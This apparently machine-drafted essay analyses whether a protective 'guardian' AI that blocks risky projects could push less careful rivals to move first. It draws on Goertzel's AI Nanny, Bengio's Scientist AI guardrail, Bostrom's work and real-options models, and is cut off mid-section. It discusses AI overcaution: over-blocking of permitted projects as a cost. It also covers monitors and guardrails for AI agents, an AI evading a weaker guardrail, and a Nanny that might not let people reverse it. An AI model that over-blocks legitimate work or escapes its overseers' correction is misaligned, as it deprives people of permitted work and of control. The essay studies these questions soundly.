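# When a protective AI blocks careful actors and less careful rivals move first

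## What a protective AI is and how blocking can backfire

A guardian AI is an advanced AI system with the task and the power to stop actions it judges likely to cause a catastrophe. These are large actions, such as training a dangerous model or growing a dangerous virus. A block is an intervention that prevents such an action. It can be a hold, which has an end date, or a veto, which doesn't. Ben Goertzel allowed for both in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), which proposed an "AI Nanny" that would delay far-superhuman AI until humanity understood it better, or forever.

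A guardian's reach is the set of actors and places for which it can both detect an action and stop it. A foreign data centre that the guardian can see on satellite images but cannot close is outside its reach.

Blocking can backfire when a protective AI stops a careful actor and a rival then carries out the same project. A careful actor is a developer, state or coalition that would carry out the project with a lower chance of catastrophe than its rivals would. An actor can be careful in this sense without being safe. For example, a laboratory that runs a 3 percent risk of disaster counts as careful if a rival laboratory would run a 6 percent risk. A rival is an actor that the AI cannot block and that could carry out the same project with less care. Displacement is the extra activity by rivals that happens because the AI blocked the careful actor.

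Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) suggest in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* that pioneers may take more care than the people who come after them, and they use nuclear weapons as an example. Scientists on the Manhattan Project wrote a report on whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Later programmes were less careful. The Soviet Union exploded a bomb over its own troops, and Indian workers dropped explosives meant for their country's first device while assembling it. These few anecdotes from one technology show at most that care can differ a lot between actors with the same project.

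As of December 2026, nobody has built a guardian AI. The closest things in use are the safety filters in commercial AI models and government restrictions on companies and laboratories. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) lists several kinds of filter: banned phrases, classifiers that recognise harmful text, a second model that judges whether an output is acceptable and, for models that use tools or run code, a monitor that inspects each action and can stop the run. The monitor works most like a guardian, but it watches only one system at a time. Government restrictions, such as export controls on advanced chips or licences for work with dangerous pathogens, are closer to a guardian in scale, but officials apply them by category, and no machine forecasts the harm of each project before it starts. A guardian would combine the monitor's case-by-case inspection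 with something like the authority of a state.

A protective AI would also make mistakes, and Amer and colleagues prove that for some rules no engineering can remove them all. Their theorem concerns filters on a language model that can produce any finite string of text. Such a filter can stop every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the rule. No algorithm can do this for a rule about what an arbitrary program will do when run, so a filter that stops every forbidden output must also stop infinitely many permitted ones. The theorem doesn't give an error rate, and a filter can still be accurate in ordinary use. Exact enforcement is also possible where a monitor sees every action and only has to stop those on a definite list. But judging that a project is "likely to cause a catastrophe" requires a forecast, which no list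 of actions can capture. A protective AI cautious enough to miss very few dangerous projects will therefore sometimes block projects that were harmless or would have helped.

### A blocking rule on paper

The most developed proposal for a rule of this kind comes from Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They want to build what they call a Scientist AI, a system that estimates how probable statements about the world are and has no goals of its own. One of its uses would be as a guardrail for a second AI, an agent that acts in the world. Before the agent's proposed action can take effect, the Scientist AI does the following:

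1. It works out the plausible interpretations of the safety rule that the agent has to obey.
2. It estimates the probability that the proposed action would violate at least one of them.
3. If that probability is above a threshold, it rejects the action.

A rule against endangering the public could be read as covering only people outside the laboratory, or as covering the staff too. If the wider reading is plausible enough, the guardrail can reject an experiment on that ground alone, even if it threatens only the staff and would be allowed under the narrower reading. The guardrail is deliberately designed to lean towards blocking. After a rejection, the system can refer the case to a human or fall back on a simpler AI that stays within narrower bounds. People, not the Scientist AI, decide how much risk is tolerable.

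Bengio and colleagues add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks, or that AI may find a way around it. They also say more research is needed to learn whether such a guardrail could guarantee safety, especially against an AI that hides its aims.

The Scientist AI is so far a design. LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025 to build it, offered a mathematical framework in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), and in November 2026 Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under construction. Even if finished, it would do less than a guardian AI. It would check the outputs of AI systems that somebody had connected to it, whereas a guardian AI would have to judge the projects of companies and governments, many of which would rather not connect.

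### Why a guardian may reach only some actors

Turchin and colleagues separate local safety solutions, which make one AI safe, from global ones, which ensure that no AI anywhere is dangerous. A local solution does not change the rest of the world unless an international agreement spreads it or the first AI built on it becomes the only global power. Most plausible protective AIs would fall between local and global.

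The guardian may belong to one state, and LawZero's funding hints at how that could happen. Canada and Germany have put 300 million Canadian dollars into its work, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, and Canada's AI minister welcomed the project as strengthening the country's "sovereign AI capacity". The funding doesn't stop LawZero from offering its guardrail to everyone, but a government that pays for a guardian can order only its own laboratories to obey it, not laboratories abroad.

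Or a company may build the guardian into its own products, as companies do with filters today. The guardian binds that company's customers only while they remain customers. If it refuses a request, the customer can try a competitor's model or run one on private machines.

The third possibility is a treaty that some states have not joined. Turchin and colleagues doubt that a worldwide ban on dangerous AI would work in a divided world, and cite the worry that it would mainly help bad actors. They argue that a United Nations agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would need such fast and forceful means of control that it would amount to a world government for AI. As a possible compromise, they suggest that the most developed countries adopt the ban and military coalitions enforce it on smaller states. That might bring in small states, but probably not a large power that stayed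 out. Bengio and colleagues likewise expect treaties to reduce the danger from hostile actors without removing it. They conclude that humanity may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against a rogue one. This is hard to reconcile with a strict blocking rule, because a cautious guardian would be inclined to stop anyone from building such an agent.

Blocking a careful actor can let a less careful rival go first only if the protective AI can stop some actors but not others. If it could stop everyone, it would stop the rival too, and if it could stop no one, it would not hold back the careful actor. The problem does not shrink steadily as the AI's reach grows, because it also depends on which actors remain outside that reach. If the AI covers nineteen of the twenty laboratories able to run a project, the problem is still serious if the twentieth is the most reckless, but smaller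 if the twentieth is years behind.

### Three hypothetical blocks

Suppose an AI developer wants to train a model that can do most of the developer's own research. It plans to train the model in stages, with outside testers checking each one. A protective AI, which runs inside the cloud company whose machines the developer rents, estimates a 3 percent risk of losing control of the model and blocks the training. A competitor with its own data centres in another country sees the leading developer stall, hurries, and trains a similar model six months later without outside testers.

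In the second case, a state runs a pathogen defence programme. Its scientists want to grow a modified virus under strict containment to develop a vaccine against it. The guardian covers every laboratory in the country and blocks the work because the virus might escape. A military laboratory in another country makes the same virus, and it leaks before anyone has a vaccine. The foreign laboratory might well have done this anyway. If so, there was no displacement in the strict sense, and the harm from the block was the loss of the defence.

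Suppose a coalition of a dozen states plans to release a small quantity of reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to test whether this can cool the planet safely. They have agreed on joint monitoring and on conditions for stopping. A protective AI set up under a treaty they all signed vetoes the test. Some years later, a state that never signed has a disastrous harvest and begins releasing particles at full scale, alone. By the time other governments object, the cooling masks so much warming that a sudden halt would also be dangerous, and the state that moved first now sets the terms for what happens next.

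### The asymmetry and the objection

The main argument for a guardian to block when in doubt is the irreversibility asymmetry. People can undo a wrong block later by letting the project go ahead, but nobody can undo a catastrophe that the guardian wrongly permitted.

The displacement objection is that a wrong block can be just as permanent. A rival beyond the guardian's reach may carry out the project first, with less care, and keep the advantage. Blocking the careful actor then raises the risk the guardian meant to lower.

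Whether a guardian can take account of this depends on how its designers write the blocking rule. The 2025 guardrail compares the estimated harm of an action with a threshold, and what happens after a refusal does not enter the sum. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, work with a comparison instead. Their system answers questions, and it withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of some harmful event $H$ by at least a threshold $\alpha$, relative to withholding it:

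$$\operatorname{logit} P(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} P(H \mid \text{withhold}) \ge \alpha, \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The same arithmetic applies to the AI developer above. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent if nobody trains the model and 3 percent if the developer does. The log-odds rise from −4.60 to −3.48, a difference of 1.12, which exceeds the threshold $\alpha$ of 0.5, so the guardian blocks the project. Now suppose that the competitor would train the model after a block, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe, but would not train it if the developer went first. The log-odds after a block are then −2.75. Letting the developer proceed lowers them by about 0.7, so the guardian permits the project under the same rule and threshold.

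Whether to block depends above all on the second term, the forecast of what follows a refusal. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues assume that withholding is the conservative option and that inaction follows it. They acknowledge that the threshold needs a separate analysis where abstaining carries its own risk. Abstaining carries such a risk in all three hypothetical blocks. The analysis would be hard to do honestly, because the 6 percent is a guess about a competitor's behaviour and a developer who wants permission has an incentive to guess high.

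Amer and colleagues also warn that erring towards blocking more is not automatically harmless. A filter that withholds permitted information may withhold a warning or a remedy, such as an unfamiliar technique that a security team needs in order to recognise a weakness. They are concerned with lost information, not with rivals, and they present these cases as possibilities without claiming that any particular filter has done such damage.

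The dispute depends on four questions. The first is how much activity moves beyond the protective AI's reach when it blocks somebody. If the competitor lacks the chips to train its model, or would have trained it on the same day anyway, the block has displaced nothing. The second is whether holding back one contestant makes a race more dangerous. The others may hurry to take the lead, or they may slow down because nobody is pulling away from them. The third is how long a first mover's advantage lasts. A lead that followers erase within a year is a much weaker reason for letting the careful actor go first than a permanent one. The fourth is whether chances to deploy defences close for good. In the pathogen case, the vaccine is most useful before the leak, so a three-month hold might have done no harm or been disastrous, depending on when the leak came.

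## The case for blocking when in doubt

The argument for blocking when in doubt comes from economists who asked when a government should allow building on wild land. Once a dam has flooded a valley, the valley is lost for good, but a government that waits can still build the dam next year. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, showed that this difference gives waiting a value that a simple expected-value calculation leaves out. The OECD describes this value as that of the information a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible step.

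### What waiting is worth

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument as a choice in two periods. A planner can develop a tract of land now or leave it wild, and development is permanent. At the start of the second period the planner learns some unknown fact $\theta$, such as how much people value the wild land, and can then develop it if that looks best. Write $B_1$ and $B_2$ for the net benefits in the two periods, with 1 for developed land and 0 for wild land:

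$$V(\text{develop now}) = B_1(1) + E[B_2(1,\theta)]$$

$$V(\text{wait}) = B_1(0) + E[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\, B_2(1,\theta)\}]$$

A planner who forgets that information is coming replaces the last term with $\max\{E[B_2(0,\theta)],\, E[B_2(1,\theta)]\}$, which amounts to choosing the second-period use today, based on expected values. The result can never exceed the correct figure, because a choice made after learning the facts is at least as good as one made before. The difference is the option value. Fisher admits that generations of analysts, himself included, made this mistake.

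A guardian deciding on a dangerous project is in the planner's position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project is safe with probability 99 percent and then worth +10, and disastrous with probability 1 percent and then worth −500. The guardian can let it go ahead now, or hold it for one period while somebody finds out which it is. A benefit that arrives a period late counts for 0.9 of its full value. Call the value of acting now $A$ and the value of waiting $W$:

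$$A = 0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times (-500) = 4.9$$

$$W = 0.9 \times (0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 0) = 8.91$$

The second line has a zero because the guardian would cancel a project that turned out to be disastrous. The project passes a simple expected-value test, since 4.9 is positive, but waiting is worth almost twice as much. The delay lowers the expected value by 0.99, while the chance to cancel raises it by 5.

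Waiting would still be better with quite different numbers. With the same payoffs and discount, it beats acting now whenever the probability of disaster is above 1 in 501, or about 0.2 percent. If the investigation might not settle the question, and the project goes ahead when it doesn't, waiting is still better as long as the chance of settling it is above about 11 percent. Fisher points out that the result does not depend on risk aversion, so a guardian that cared only about the average outcome would also wait.

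The same arithmetic counts against a permanent veto of this project, which is worth 0, less than acting now. Option value supports a hold during which somebody investigates. If nobody learns anything in the meantime, waiting is worth only 0.9 × 4.9 = 4.41, which is also less than acting now. This is a problem for AI because some of the evidence may come only from the work itself. A guardian that stops a developer from training even a small version of a model may also stop the research that would show whether the large version is safe.

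*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. That exception matters little in the example, where a one-period delay loses a tenth of the benefit and the disaster is fifty times larger than the gain.

A bigger weakness is that $W$ is correct only if the option is still available after the wait. In Fisher's model, nobody else can build on the land while the planner waits. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, says explicitly that most investments are hard to reverse and that firms can delay them while they wait for news about prices and costs. If a rival can carry out the project during the hold (preemption), 8.91 is too high.

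### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) sketched an AI that would place a hold on the whole planet. The AI Nanny would be smarter than people, very roughly by as much as people are smarter than apes. It would watch the world through online and physical surveillance systems and control a huge force of robots. Its builders would give it fixed goals and strong inhibitions against changing them or rapidly raising its own intelligence.

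The Nanny's goals would include helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods, and preventing anyone from developing technology that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals. It would also avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance, and would stay open to the suggestion that it had misread its instructions. Within 200 years it would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI.

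Goertzel calls the idea odious and compares it to government, but defends it as better than the alternatives. He argues that nobody can halt technology, that ever smaller groups will be able to do ever more damage with it, and that people will become less able to monitor what others are building. He also thinks a Nanny would be much easier to make than a far-superhuman AI that reliably stayed friendly. He considers all of these claims likely but not certain. The time limit comes from his value judgment that a permanent or very long restraint on new technology is undesirable.

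Goertzel says the Nanny's 200-year term is somewhat arbitrary. If people still didn't know how to build far-superhuman AI safely when it ended, they could start the Nanny again. If they found out after only twenty years, they would have to wait out the other 180, and Goertzel recommends patience. By the logic of option value, this end date is badly chosen because a hold is worthwhile only while there is something left to learn, and the date doesn't depend on what people have learned.

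Goertzel concedes that a Nanny would "sort of" require a world government. Either one party would install it without asking the others, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do today. He thinks this cooperation would become easier once leaders saw the danger. Turchin and colleagues warn that using the first advanced AI to take over the world gives people a motive to militarise AI, which makes installing a Nanny unilaterally dangerous even before anyone succeeds.

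Goertzel also anticipated the displacement objection. He rejected calls for countries to give up dangerous technologies voluntarily, writing that if the United States stopped work on AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would most likely see "a fantastic economic and political opportunity". He took this as a reason to build a guardian, since restraint by one country fails if others don't copy it. But the argument supports only a guardian that also covers China and Russia. A guardian with authority over American laboratories alone would cause the halt that he expected rivals to exploit.

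Goertzel also admits that somebody might notice a fatal flaw shortly after the Nanny starts, when it is too late to undo the mistake, and his entire answer is "Oops." Switching on the Nanny would itself be an irreversible act with uncertain results, so the argument for waiting applies to the Nanny as much as to the projects it would block. Goertzel does say that people should get a feel for how it behaves before they give it too much power. Without such a trial, the claim that people can always reverse a wrong block is doubtful, because they could reverse it only if the Nanny let them.

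### The vulnerable world

Goertzel thought technology would probably put more destructive power into fewer hands. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined what would follow if it did. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

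Bostrom's main illustration is an alternate history in which anybody could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. In reality, an atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. If bombs were easy to make, deterrence would not be enough, since among millions of people there are always a few who would destroy a city even if it killed them. Governments couldn't remove all the glass and metal from the world either. Nobody knew before doing the research that bombs would be hard to make, so Bostrom thinks we were lucky.

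Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing even the worst crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people and governments act from a wide range of motives. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade.

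Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, it is a strong reason for a guardian with complete reach. He writes that if a single release of a virus could kill billions, even one state without adequate controls would be unacceptable. Elsewhere he observes that more caution by the first actor to reach a risky technology could help, but only if incautious actors don't quickly follow, or if somebody has made the world safer in the meantime.

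The system Bostrom sketches for catching individuals resembles a guardian. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, ironically named the "freedom tag". AI programs classify what the wearer is doing, and human officers review anything suspicious and can send the police. He estimates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 percent of world output. He warns that such a system could entrench a tyranny. It would also do little about dangerous acts by states, because states would run it. For those, he looks to global governance strong enough to prohibit an act everywhere.

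Bostrom argues against waiting until a black ball appears to build the controls, because they would take years to set up and the warning might be as short as hours or days. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. International cooperation is not always that slow, and Bostrom notes that countries solved the problem of ozone depletion by treaty. But it is hard to see how a guardian could gain worldwide reach in the few days after a threat became obvious.

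Even a short hold can help in a vulnerable world. Bostrom wants people to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that defences arrive before the threat, or at least soon after. If a technology carries a substantial risk every month until defences are ready, delaying it by a month removes a month of risk.

One of Bostrom's examples closely resembles the sum with $A$ and $W$. Scientists on the Manhattan Project calculated that an atomic explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom asks what would have happened if they had instead found a 1 percent chance of ending life on Earth, with ten more years of study needed to settle the matter. The project's leaders would have wanted everyone to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler might not, and they might have decided that the test was worth the risk. Bostrom thinks a race to build superintelligent AI could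 put a leading developer in the same position.

According to Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed the danger of a runaway reaction with Hitler, which may have further reduced Hitler's interest in the bomb. One minister's account is weak evidence, but it helps the case for waiting because it suggests that a feared rival can be more hesitant than his competitors think.

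### When the most optimistic actor decides

A vulnerable world is dangerous partly because some people want to do harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that a problem would remain even if everyone meant well. In their example, each of twenty countries can cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen study the idea and decide against it, but the twentieth judges that the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, so the most optimistic country has decided for all twenty.

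In their model, $N$ actors each estimate the value $V$ of a project to the world. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error, and the errors are independent. An actor goes ahead if its own estimate is positive. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the probability that at least one actor goes ahead is

$$P = 1 - F(-V)^N$$

Suppose a harmful project has a true value of −1, and the errors in actors' estimates of that value follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single actor would wrongly go ahead 16 percent of the time. The probability that at least one actor goes ahead is about 50 percent with four actors, 58 percent with five, and 97 percent with twenty. This happens even though no actor is selfish or biased, because the highest estimate determines whether the project goes ahead, and that estimate tends to rise as the number of actors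 grows.

In AI, the actors with the highest estimates are probably those most confident they can build it safely. Turchin and colleagues suggest that the curse may lead these groups in particular to do too much.

Bostrom and colleagues give several real cases. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, released a dozen or two rabbits for sport, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. Many others could have released rabbits before him. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he feared Germany was working on a bomb, and this started the British project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

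Actors can correct for the tilt towards action by each requiring a higher estimate of a project's value before going ahead. If projects are as likely to be good as bad and everyone's errors are as large as above, two actors should each go ahead only when their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four actors only when it exceeds 1. Alternatively, the group can let one member decide for everybody. Bostrom and colleagues show that even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest decide, removes the tilt, although it doesn't protect against that person's own mistakes.

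A guardian that covers everyone would have the same effect as letting the tallest member decide for the group. In the example with twenty actors, it would replace the highest of twenty estimates with a single estimate. If the guardian judged no better than an average actor, the probability that the harmful project goes ahead would fall from 97 to 16 percent. If its designers also told it to block when in doubt, by permitting only projects that it valued above 1, the probability would fall to about 2 percent, but the guardian would also block some good projects.

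If several guardians each had a veto, the most pessimistic one would decide, and the group would block too much. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any one of five countries can block a resolution.

Bostrom and colleagues also concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on an internet forum, takes up this concession and argues that acting alone has mostly been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues answer that the successes may simply be easier to remember, and that other pressures in the past, such as deference to the Church, held people back so strongly that some extra boldness did good. Neither side has counted the cases. But the worst case matters more to a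 guardian than the average, because a thousand useful acts of defiance would not make up for one that ended civilisation.

A remedy for the unilateralist's curse works only if it covers everyone. Bostrom and colleagues point out that obeying national laws only moves the curse to the level of countries, because the country that thinks best of a project is the one most likely to allow it. They also describe five countries that can each alter the climate. Four agree to abide by a majority vote, but the fifth wants to vote and still go ahead whatever the result.

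Suppose the guardian can block only nineteen of the twenty actors, and it blocks all nineteen. By their formula, if the twentieth judges as well as the others, the probability that the harmful project goes ahead falls from 97 to 16 percent. But the actor it cannot block may well be the least careful. The probability is 50 percent if that actor overrates such projects by 1 on average, and 84 percent if it overrates them by 2. Making the guardian stricter with the other nineteen cannot lower these figures, because only the twentieth can still go ahead.

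On these numbers a partial veto still looks better than none, partly because Bostrom and colleagues assume that a project has the same value whoever carries it out. They also assume that each actor decides independently, so nobody hurries because another actor has had to stop. Under those assumptions, blocking a careful actor from a harmful project may not help, but it can't add to the danger.

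## The objection that a block cannot always be undone

The displacement objection drops those two assumptions. If the actor outside the guardian's reach is less careful, or hurries because the careful actor had to stop, a block can add to the danger. It can also destroy the option to go ahead later, which made waiting worthwhile. By the time the guardian lifts the block, a rival may have released an untested model or begun cooling the planet on its own, and permission to go ahead is worth much less than before.

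Economists call such a move preemption, meaning that one actor removes or devalues an option that another was waiting to use. They developed the theory for firms deciding when to enter a market or start a research project.

### Why rivals move early

In the standard theory of option value, only one decision-maker can take the opportunity. Weeds (1999), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, notes that this is rare in business. An oil lease or a patent gives one firm the sole right to a project, so that firm can take its time. Most other firms could lose the opportunity to a competitor while they wait.

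Suppose two identical firms could launch the same product, and the first to launch gets the whole market. With invented numbers, a launch would lose 1 in the first year, because the product isn't ready. It would earn 1 in the second year, 4 in the third, 8 in the fourth, 9 in the fifth and less after that. A firm without a competitor would wait until the fifth year. With a competitor, the reasoning runs as follows:

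1. If firm A plans to launch in year five, firm B can launch in year four and earn 8 instead of nothing.
2. Firm A expects this and would rather earn 4 in year three than nothing.
3. Firm B expects that and would rather earn 1 in year two.
4. Neither firm launches in year one, because it would lose money.

So one firm launches in year two, and a project that could have earned 9 earns 1. If the firms could move on any day instead of once a year, even that 1 would shrink towards zero. Weeds describes the same result when two identical firms compete for a prize that goes entirely to the first. The value of waiting disappears, and a firm invests as soon as the payoff becomes positive. The simple expected-value test, which Fisher criticised for ignoring the value of waiting, is then the right test again.

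The economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analysed this kind of race in 1985, for firms adopting a new technology whose payoffs were certain. *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?* (Mason and Weeds, 2003) credits them with the principle of rent equalisation, under which the leader moves when leading and following are worth the same to it. The leader would prefer to move later, but then its competitor would lead instead.

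Mason and Weeds add uncertainty to the race. In their model, each of two firms can pay a fixed cost once, which it can never recover. The first to do so earns $\theta_t$ at time $t$ for as long as it is alone, where $\theta_t$ fluctuates randomly around a trend. Once the second firm has also invested, they earn

$$\text{leader: } (1+\delta_L)\,\theta_t \qquad\qquad \text{follower: } (1+\delta_F)\,\theta_t, \qquad \delta_F \le \delta_L$$

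The gap between $\delta_L$ and $\delta_F$ is the lasting reward for moving first. Mason and Weeds find that preemption reduces, and may eliminate, the option value created by uncertainty and irreversibility. The leader also invests earlier than is best for the two firms combined, because it ignores the loss its move causes the follower.

One of the paper's examples is two firms deciding whether to set up websites in the early years of the internet. Neither knows how much a site will earn, which is a reason to wait. But there is only one business.com, and the firm that registers such an address first gets it cheaply. By the time of the paper, an auction site listed that name at 7.5 million dollars. A firm that waited could still build a website but could no longer get the same address at the same price.

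For a planner with no competitor, more uncertainty is a reason to wait longer, and the advice to block when in doubt is based on this. But Mason and Weeds show that in a race, more uncertainty can make the first investment happen sooner. One possible reason is that the follower, facing more uncertainty, waits longer before joining in, so the leader has the market to itself for longer and gains more from going first.

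Firms in these models count only their own profits, so a project's harm to everyone else doesn't delay them. That makes the objection stronger for dangerous projects, because a rival may go ahead once the project pays for itself, even if it is bad for the world. The models also contain no guardian. Suppose a guardian stops firm A from launching before year five, and firm B knows this. Firm B no longer has to fear a launch in year two or three, so it earns the most by waiting until year four. The hold ensures that firm B goes first, but it also gives firm B two more years to prepare, which it may or may not spend on safety.

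A guardian that could stop both firms would do much better. Weeds cites earlier work on a market where the leader is chosen in advance and the other firm can't invest until the leader has. The firms may then achieve the outcome they would have chosen together. A guardian that could stop both could likewise reserve the first move for the careful actor, which could then wait without being overtaken, as the holder of an oil lease can.

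### When nobody wants to go first

Weeds also finds equilibria in which two competing firms wait longer than a single firm would. Each knows that if it starts research, the other will immediately follow, beginning a race for the patent. Both do better if that race starts later, so both wait. She compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack at a moderate pace until one starts to sprint near the end. If AI developers are in this position, blocking the one about to start could delay the race for all of them.

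Dai, Jiang and Wang (2022), in *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage*, study a market in which the second firm to enter has an advantage. They keep most of Steven Grenadier's 1996 model, in which two firms enter a market too soon because each wants to be first. But they make entry cheaper for the follower, which can watch the leader's mistakes and copy what works. The follower's entry cost $K_2$ is at most half the leader's cost $K_1$, and the two firms share profits equally once both have entered.

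The follower then enters immediately after the leader, so the leader never enjoys a period alone. Each firm waits for the other to go first, in what economists call a war of attrition. When the market is profitable enough, each firm enters at random, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between entering now and waiting a little longer. If the whole market earns $x$ a year and the interest rate is $r$, that rate is

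$$\lambda^* = \frac{x/2 - rK_1}{K_1 - K_2}$$

The numerator is what a firm gives up by waiting another year, which is its half of the profits less the interest on the entry cost. The denominator is what it saves if the other firm goes first. In an invented example, a firm gives up 10 a year by waiting and would save 20 by following. The other firm then enters at a rate of 0.5 a year, so the average wait is two years. If following saved 40, the average wait would be four years. Dai and colleagues conclude that the firms enter far too late and that the delay destroys a good deal of the project's value.

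A guardian would have much less to fear from a rival that plans to copy the careful actor's work, because blocking the careful actor also leaves the rival with nothing to copy. Applying the first-mover models to AI therefore assumes that leading is worth more than following, which may be true of only some projects. A laboratory that wants to sell a chatbot can learn a lot from its competitors' products, while a state that expects the first very powerful AI to give it military dominance has little reason to follow.

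### How likely the rival has to be

The example with $A$ and $W$ can show how likely preemption must be before a hold does more harm than good. All the numbers are invented, and none is an estimate about a real project. Letting the careful actor go ahead now was worth $A = 4.9$, and holding the project for one period while somebody investigated it was worth $W = 8.91$. Let $h$ be the probability that a rival carries out the project during the hold, and let $R$ be what that outcome is worth to the world. Assume for the moment that the rival's move ends the careful actor's chance, and that the rival would have stayed out if the careful actor had gone first. Blocking is then better when

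$$(1-h)\,W + h\,R > A \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad h < \frac{W-A}{W-R}$$

The numerator is the gain from waiting if nobody interferes. The denominator is the loss if the rival gets there first.

Suppose the rival's project has a 4 percent chance of disaster, compared with 1 percent for the careful actor's, and is otherwise worth nothing to the world. Then $R = 0.04 \times (-500) = -20$, and the threshold is 4.01 divided by 28.91, or about 14 percent. The guardian should block the careful actor's project if the chance that the rival moves during the hold is below this threshold, and permit it if the chance is higher.

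The rival's success may also do lasting harm without any accident, for example if it uses its lead to dominate everyone else. If this lock-in costs the world 30, $R$ falls to $-20 + 0.96 \times (-30) = -48.8$, and the threshold halves to about 7 percent. The threshold is very sensitive to what people assume about the rival:

| The rival's project | $R$ | Blocking is better while $h$ is below |
|---|---|---|
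| As safe and as useful as the careful actor's | 4.9 | 100% |
| Disastrous 4% of the time, otherwise worth 10 | −10.4 | 21% |
| Disastrous 4% of the time, otherwise worth 0 | −20 | 14% |
| Disastrous 4% of the time, otherwise a lasting loss of 30 | −48.8 | 7% |

In the top row, the guardian loses nothing by blocking, even if the rival is almost certain to go first. Displacement is harmful only if the rival is less careful or would use its success in a worse way. Anyone who wants the guardian to give way therefore has to show that a rival is likely to move and would do worse.

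So far the careful actor's success has always stopped the rival, which is a generous assumption for the objection. A competitor with its own data centres may train its model whoever goes first. Suppose the rival would move with probability 0.2 even if the guardian let the careful actor proceed, and that its −20 then comes on top of the careful actor's 4.9. Letting the project go ahead is now worth only $4.9 + 0.2 \times (-20) = 0.9$, and the threshold becomes

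$$h < \frac{8.91 - 0.9}{8.91 + 20} \approx 0.28$$

The threshold doubles from 14 to 28 percent because harm that the rival would do anyway doesn't count against the block. At the threshold, the block has raised the rival's chance of moving from 20 to 28 percent. This displacement of about 8 percentage points is smaller than the 14 points the guardian could accept before. The guardian can accept less because a rival who moves during the hold also makes the careful actor lose its own project, and this now happens at least a fifth of the time.

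A guardian that counted only disasters and ignored a project's benefits would tolerate more displacement. The careful actor's project carries a 1 percent risk of disaster, and the rival's carries a 4 percent risk. If the investigation during the hold catches every disaster, holding is safer as long as it raises the rival's chance of moving by less than 25 percentage points. The displacement objection is therefore stronger for people who also value the project's benefits than for people who care only about avoiding catastrophe.

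The quality of the investigation also matters. If it has only an even chance of settling whether the project is safe, and the project goes ahead if the question stays unsettled, $W$ falls from 8.91 to 6.66. With $R$ at −20 and a rival that the careful actor's success would stop, the threshold then drops from 14 percent to under 7 percent.

Short holds also do better under the formula, because $h$ is the chance that the rival moves before the hold ends. If the rival has a 2 percent chance of moving in any month, that chance reaches 13 percent after seven months and 22 percent after a year. With a threshold of 14 percent, a seven-month hold is worthwhile but a year-long one isn't. With the 7 percent threshold for lock-in, the limit is three months. Even a good investigation comes too late to be useful if it takes longer than that.

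These calculations clarify the argument, but it is still hard to apply. The right decision can depend on whether a foreign laboratory has a 10 or a 20 percent chance of finishing a project this year, and few outsiders could tell which.

### Competitor clauses in developers' safety policies

No guardian applies this formula, but two leading AI developers use similar reasoning in their safety policies, which work like a block that a company places on itself. The policies set out the safeguards required for each dangerous ability a model might have, and when the company will stop if it lacks them.

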